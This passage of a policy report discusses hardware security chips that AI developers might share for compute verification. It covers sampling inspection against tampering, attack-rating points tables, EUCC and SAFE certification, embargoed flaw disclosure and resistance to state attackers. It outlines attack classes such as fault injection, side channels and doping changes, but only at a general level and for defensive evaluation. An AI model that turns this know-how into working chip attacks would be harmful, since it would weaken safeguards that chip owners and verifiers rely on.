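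Physically inspecting randomly selected chips is a more thorough check. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the job to a small group of experts from each country, working under strict secrecy. A laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time, photographs each under an electron microscope and compares the images with the layout. This destroys the chip, so the members can inspect only a sample.

Whether inspecting a sample of the chips is enough depends on what the attacker changed. The table assumes an order of 100,000 chips and an inspection that always detects an altered chip.

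| What someone altered | Chance that 20 chips include one | Chance that 300 chips include one |
|---|---|---|
| The masks, and so every chip | 100% | 100% |
| 1% of the chips | 18% | 95% |
| 50 chips meant for one data centre | 1% | 14% |

Inspecting a few chips is therefore a good defence against a dishonest foundry that changes the masks, but not against somebody who swaps a box of chips on the way to a customer. To guard against swaps, the members need sealed shipments and should authenticate each chip on arrival. They should also draw the samples themselves from stock that is ready to install, because a supplier could pick only good chips.

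Some changes could escape even a careful inspection. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could weaken a random number generator by altering the doping (the traces of other elements that make silicon conduct) without changing the wiring. Other researchers later found ways to reveal such changes with an electron microscope, but inspectors have to know to look for them. Inspectors also need a reference to compare the chip with. The pool won't have one for a block whose supplier sent its layout straight to the foundry, so before buying the block, it should require the supplier to give the inspectors a confidential copy of the layout.

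An inspector also cannot see whether someone copied a key. If the factory generates each chip's secret and writes it into the fuses, a dishonest employee can keep a list of the secrets, and every chip will still match the layout. Having each chip generate its own secret is safer. Caliptra already lets the owner add a random value, which limits the damage if the factory's copy leaks.

Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to rely less on inspection. One is to run the checking logic on an FPGA, whose regular structure is easier to examine and whose configuration anyone can audit. The owner can also load different configurations that do the same job, so a saboteur at the factory can't predict which circuits will hold the secrets. The other is to buy processors from several manufacturers, give them all the same instructions and compare their outputs, using the majority result when there are three processors.

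Using several manufacturers would require a separate layout and production run for each foundry, and it would not catch a mistake in the common RTL, which would appear in every chip. It could also give a saboteur more places to interfere. For example, if two chips both had to approve an action, sabotaging either one could block it. The risk is modest for a chip that only reports, and using two foundries in different countries might persuade a rival government more than any number of photographs from one foundry.

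## Testing the chip against attack and sharing the results

An attacker may still be able to extract the keys from a chip that matches its design exactly. To test for this, the pool needs a laboratory that specializes in attacking chips, and there may be few. ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), a collection of interviews from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a market for certification skills that "already faces some shortages". It gives no figures, but it is more direct evidence of a shortage of evaluators than any survey of chip designers.

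### What evaluators look for

Evaluators first read the design documents, RTL and firmware to decide which attacks are worth trying. They then work on the chip itself.

| Work | Purpose | Main skills | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and design review | To find mistakes and likely weak points | Hardware design, firmware, cryptography | Ordinary computers and analysis software, under €10,000 |
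| Side-channel measurement | To learn whether power use, timing or radio emissions reveal a key | Statistics, signal processing, cryptography | Oscilloscopes, from under €10,000 to much more |
| Fault injection | To learn whether a disturbance makes the chip skip a check or make a revealing error | Electronics, and close knowledge of the firmware | Voltage equipment under €10,000, or laser stations at €10,000–200,000 |
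| Physical inspection | To learn whether someone could read or alter the circuits directly | Failure analysis, materials science | The best electron microscopes and ion-beam machines, over €200,000 each |

The price bands come from ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the European rules for rating attacks on small security chips. Equipment for the voltage drop that opens the debug port is in the cheapest band, so the price of tools does very little to protect the four developers against that attack. Skill is a bigger obstacle. Under these rules, experts can adapt an attack to an unfamiliar chip, while proficient people can only follow existing instructions and adjust the settings.

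Testing a new chip takes about three person-months once the paper analysis is finished, so four chips would take about a person-year. At the pool's illustrative rate of $400,000 per engineer-year, the labour for one chip costs $100,000, though a specialist laboratory may well charge more. Members can reuse the results. If one of them adds its own software to a certified chip, the laboratory can test the combination in one to three person-months, because it relies on a report from the first evaluation instead of attacking the chip again.

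### How competing chip makers share attacks

The European smart-card industry, which makes the chips in bank cards and passports, has pooled this expertise more thoroughly than any other industry described here. Its main forum is a closed group, the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), which grew out of an informal group called ISCI. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* lists ISCI's participants as chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certifiers and service providers. The participants wanted different laboratories to reach comparable results. By 2013, French, German, Dutch, Spanish and British government agencies were also contributing to the rating method, according to Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013).

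JHAS maintains a common list of attacks and a points system for rating them. Laboratories must consider every attack on the list but need not carry out all of them, and the rules encourage them to look for new ones. When someone invents an attack, the time and skill this took initially count toward the attack's difficulty. Certifiers then set a date after which that time and skill no longer count. An unchanged chip can therefore pass one evaluation and fail a later one.

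The group limits what its members reveal about their products. The points tables and a general outline of each attack are public, but anyone who wants the details has to ask a certifier. Schröder explains in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* that the group based its worked examples on theoretical designs, partly to protect hardware developers' property. The four AI developers could do the same with faults on their own boards. If C's board lacks a filter, the core team can describe an imaginary board with the same fault.

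Competitors have good reasons to take part. A chip maker that spends heavily on protection wants laboratories to hold its rivals to the same standard, and each member learns about attacks it would otherwise have to discover itself. But chip makers also help write the method used to rate their own chips. The industry association Eurosmart runs the group, and its *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* names an employee of the chip maker STMicroelectronics as director. Certifiers and laboratories also take part, which should limit the chip makers' influence.

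A common list can also lead every laboratory to miss the same thing. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed a side channel in cryptographic software from the chip maker Infineon. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 top-level evaluations. The pool should therefore have its laboratory cover the common list and pay a second team to work without the list.

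### Rating one attack

The points system separates finding an attack from repeating it. The first attacker has to work out what to do, and the rules assume they then give complete instructions to someone else, who repeats the attack on another chip. Evaluators give points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of chips and equipment needed, and more points mean a harder attack.

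Suppose the laboratory opens the debug port on the pool's first prototype. The designers then add glitch detectors and redundant checks, and the laboratory tries again. The assumptions below are illustrative, but the points come from the published tables.

| Factor | Prototype: finding | Prototype: repeating | Improved chip: finding | Improved chip: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
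| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Experts in two fields: 7 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 30: 1 | Under 30: 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 16 | 16 |

The attack scores 18 on the prototype and 32 on the improved chip. These totals translate into resistance levels as follows:

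| Total points | The chip resists attackers of this strength |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

The easiest successful attack determines the result, so the prototype resists only basic attackers, while the improved chip narrowly reaches the top level if nobody finds an easier attack. If repeating the attack took under a week instead of under a month, it would score 4 points for time instead of 6, and the total would fall to 30, which is in the moderate band. The developer can challenge the laboratory's estimates, and the certifier settles any remaining disagreement.

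An open design earns no points for secrecy. If the attack had required closely guarded design documents, finding it would have added 4 to 9 points, and the same weak prototype could have scored as much as 27. The pool's chip has to earn those points by resisting attacks. That makes a high score harder to reach but more meaningful to a rival government, which might obtain secret documents anyway. Attacks that depend on the confidential layout could still earn some points for secrecy.

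If every chip contained the same master key, an attacker who extracted it once would not need to repeat the attack. The rules would therefore give no points for repeating it, and the improved chip's rating would fall from 32 to 16. This is another reason for each chip to generate its own secret.

Laboratories often ask for samples that can run any test program or whose keys they already know, because these make weak points much faster to find. The rules add as many as 9 points if an attacker would struggle to get such a sample, and none if anyone can get one. The pool will want to give development chips to outside researchers, but it should first have the laboratory work out how much easier these chips would make an attack.

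### What changed under EUCC

Until recently, European certificates for these chips relied on SOG-IS, an agreement among national agencies to accept each other's results. An EU scheme called EUCC, which has applied since February 2025, is replacing it. Both use Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluation. Pierre-Jean Verrando, who administers EUCC's new industry body, told ENISA that there was no real difference between the two from a policy perspective. But several practical changes affect a pool.

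The rating rules are now part of EU law, which makes them slower to update. National authorities endorsed the current version in March 2025, but according to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, the amendment that brought it into force was not adopted until December, even though the update mainly clarified who may see certain information. Attackers will not wait nine months, so the pool's own list of attacks should be easier to change.

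The new industry body, the EUCC ISAC, has about 50 members and drafts technical documents for the authorities to approve. ISCI has been moving into it, according to ICCC's conference programme *ISCI ISAC 2026 (B23c)* (2026). Companies can join if they certify products under EUCC or are preparing to. The pool's non-profit could probably qualify by submitting the security chip, which would give D access to a community it could hardly join alone. But anything the core team learned there in confidence would have to stay out of the pool's public repository.

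EUCC also requires laboratories to separate consultancy from evaluation. Applus+, a Spanish testing company, told ENISA that it had to reorganise its staff into two teams. The separation reduces the risk that evaluators approve their own advice, but stops the same few experts from doing both jobs on one project.

Private companies may now issue certificates at the "substantial" level, which is below "high". The cost of a high-level certificate depends on the country. Applus+ says the Spanish authority issues these certificates free, while applicants in the Netherlands pay a private certifier. Applus+ is authorised in both countries so that its customers can choose between them. Customers might also choose whichever certifier seems more lenient, so national authorities review each other's work.

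Finally, certification now continues after the certificate is issued. Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) criticized SOG-IS certificates for showing only that a product was secure when it was certified. EUCC requires certificate holders to have a process for handling vulnerabilities and issuing patches. A holder can also have an unchanged chip tested against newer attacks. Under the text of the regulation on Lexaris, the original laboratory does this testing, which saves time because it can reuse its earlier results, though it may also repeat its earlier mistakes.

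### Who pays the evaluator and who reads the report

The Open Compute Project, where Caliptra's specification first appeared, runs a lighter scheme called SAFE, meant to save cloud companies from each auditing the same device. A device maker hires a reviewer from an approved list, and the two agree on a threat model. The reviewer examines the product, checks the fixes and signs a short report that anyone can read once it is published. *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, by IOActive, an approved reviewer, explains that the report identifies the exact firmware version and scores each finding. The deepest hardware reviews use the smart-card industry's scoring method.

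According to NCC Group, another approved reviewer, a SAFE report assures readers only that a review took place using a common approach. The scheme also did not originally specify what security features a device should have. The Open Compute Project added a set of requirements in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

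The device maker also controls publication. IOActive tells customers that they can delay a report until they have fixed the problems, or withhold it, and that only they can submit it. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the reviewer submits it instead. If IOActive is right, buyers see a biased selection of reports, because makers are less likely to publish bad ones. The four developers should promise in advance to publish their reports by a fixed date, whatever the result.

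SAFE also shows how small this field is. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft, who helped start Caliptra, also helps lead SAFE. NCC Group helped write SAFE's test methods and then reviewed Caliptra's firmware under the scheme. This overlap is probably hard to avoid with so few specialists, but an outsider could reasonably ask for a reviewer with fewer connections to the project.

OpenTitan has a different arrangement with Fraunhofer AISEC, a German public research institute. In 2026 the institute became an official security testing partner, to test designs before and after tape-out. It has already evaluated engineering and production chips with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and its work led to several hardening measures. Early testing is valuable because a weakness found only in a finished chip can mean a respin. The institute also helps refine the defences it tests, so under EUCC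 it would probably need separate teams for advice and evaluation.

| | EUCC | SAFE | Fraunhofer AISEC and OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The chip maker, including a certifier's fee in some countries | The device maker | Not given in the announcement |
| Who sees the full findings | The chip maker, laboratory and certifier | The device maker, and cloud customers under a confidentiality agreement if it chooses | The design teams, with no other readers named |
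| What the public sees | A certificate | A short report, if the maker publishes it | A general summary, and the open design |
| Protection against a laboratory that pleases its client | The certifier can overrule it, and accreditors check its competence | An approved list, a signed report and the reviewer's reputation | The institute's reputation, and outsiders' freedom to repeat the tests |

EUCC has the strongest protection of the three because someone other than the client can reject the laboratory's conclusions. But none fully solves the problem. In EUCC and SAFE, the client chooses who tests its product, and the OpenTitan announcement mentions no independent check on the evaluator.

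Combining an EUCC evaluation with a SAFE report would work best for the shared chip. The evaluation would supply the independent certifier, and the report would give customers more detail than a certificate does. The pool's independent chair should choose the laboratory and pay it a fixed fee regardless of the result. All four members should receive the full report directly from the laboratory, with any details of a member's own board in a separate annex. Repeated ratings of 31 or 32, or final reports much milder than the drafts, would be warning signs.

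### When someone finds a flaw in the shared chip

Since the members will not vote on disclosure, the founding agreement could set this timetable:

1. The finder tells the core team's security contact, a role shared by two or three named people. A member's own engineers must do this within two days of confirming the flaw.
2. Within a week, the core team and the laboratory reproduce the flaw and rate it with the points tables.
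3. The core team then tells everyone who runs the chip at the same time, including former members and outside buyers such as E. They all receive instructions for temporary protection. Only the engineers working on the repair receive the full details.
4. The pool publishes the flaw after 90 days if firmware can fix it, or after 180 days if the fault is in the hardware.
5. If attackers start using the flaw or the details leak, the pool publishes its advice immediately.

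Ninety days is a common limit for keeping a software flaw secret. Hardware flaws take longer because more companies have to coordinate their repairs. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, for example, stayed secret for about seven months. The core team should be able to extend an embargo only once, with the chair's approval and for a stated technical reason.

Telling outside buyers early makes a leak more likely, but telling only members would leave E's customers exposed while its competitors repaired their servers. If the flaw is in a block from OpenTitan or Caliptra, the core team has to tell that project too. The engineers should prepare the repair in a private copy of the repository, because a public change could reveal the flaw. The pool also has to meet any legal deadline for reporting attacks to the authorities, even if the embargo is still in force.

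Rivalry makes some of these steps harder. Suppose A finds a flaw two weeks before C launches a service for hospitals. A could quietly repair its own servers and let C launch with the flaw, or it could tell the hospitals about it. Under the agreement, no member should install a permanent repair before the others know about the flaw, unless it is under attack, and nobody should mention the flaw to customers during the embargo. A should still receive public credit afterwards, so that its engineers have a reason to keep looking for flaws.

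C may claim that the flaw is too minor to disclose. The laboratory's rating should settle this, since both A and C have a commercial interest in the answer. If the fault is only on C's board, the others should learn of it without C being named, as with any other attack finding. An outside researcher has not signed the agreement and can publish at any time, so the pool needs to reply quickly and meet its own deadlines.

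Sometimes the fault is in the silicon and nobody can patch it. Owners of older YubiKeys, small security keys for logging in, were in this position after the Infineon disclosure, because the keys' firmware cannot be updated. A server operator has more options:

- change the firmware so that it avoids the faulty circuit or checks its result twice, at some cost in speed;
- move important keys to unaffected chips and replace any that an attacker may have copied;
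- have verifiers reject the affected chips' attestations, or accept them for fewer purposes;
- keep the servers in locked cages with cameras, if the attack requires physical access and the owner isn't the suspected attacker;
- make a corrected chip and replace the old ones.

Replacing the chips is the most complete remedy but also the slowest. A respin could take about eight months, so the pool would have to publish a hardware flaw before corrected chips were available. Replacing C's 40,000 security chips at $20 each would cost $800,000 for the chips alone. If each replacement takes half an hour, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about ten person-years, which is manageable if the chips are on plug-in cards. A could not replace a block inside its accelerators without replacing the accelerators.

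In the meantime, each member should tell its customers which claims it can no longer support. For example, if a voltage drop opens the debug port, the chip's attestation may still protect against tampering over a network, but no longer against tampering by a technician in the server room.

### Whether a high rating is enough against a state

Petrie and colleagues want their guarantee processor and its enclosure to resist state-level attackers who own the hardware. Existing evaluations do not establish this level of resistance. The top rating starts at 31 points, but an attack on a public design could score more than 50 if it needed the maximum time, expertise, chips and equipment in the scoring tables. The improved chip in the example reached the top level even though the laboratory had found a working attack. That attack needed experts in two fields, specialised equipment and a little over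 a month, all of which a government could easily provide.

According to the rules, an evaluator is also unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a chip, while a state could assign twenty people to it for three years. In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the confidential-computing protections of widely used processors.

The rules also assume that an attacker can't easily get many chips, which isn't true of the owner of an AI data centre. If a manufacturer makes 100,000 chips, an attack counts as impractical when finding it takes 2,000 chips or more, or repeating it takes 500 or more. This makes sense for bank cards, because a criminal would struggle to collect that many, but C already has 40,000 security chips. It could sacrifice 2,000 of them for $40,000, and an attack that succeeded on only one chip in 600 would still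 work on about 67 of its chips. The laboratory should therefore rate attacks by the owner separately, without treating the need for many chips as an obstacle.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker may need the key from only one chip to steal a model, but could have to attack thousands to falsify the records of a large training run. If repeating the attack takes an expert three weeks per chip, 10,000 chips would take more than 600 expert-years, which would be slow and hard to hide, even for a government. The attack takes far less work if a single stolen key can sign for many machines, so verifiers have to check whether the same chip appears to be in two places at once.

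The enclosure needs its own evaluation. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) describes a European method, developed with a separate industry group, for evaluating devices in protective boxes, such as the modules banks use to store keys and the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours. This method is a better starting point for the guarantee processor than the smart-card rules, but the evaluators would still need a much larger budget and would have to assume that the owner is the attacker.

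The pool could pay for a longer test. Five specialists working for a year would cost about $2 million at the illustrative rate, around 6% of the pool's budget for design and review. The pool could also offer rewards to outside researchers and give sample chips to government laboratories in several countries. Those laboratories may have the best equipment, but they have a reason to keep a good attack secret, so their silence would be weak evidence that the chip is secure. Until such tests are done, the four developers can reasonably use a high rating to reassure hospitals about thieves and dishonest technicians, but not to reassure a government about attacks by another government.
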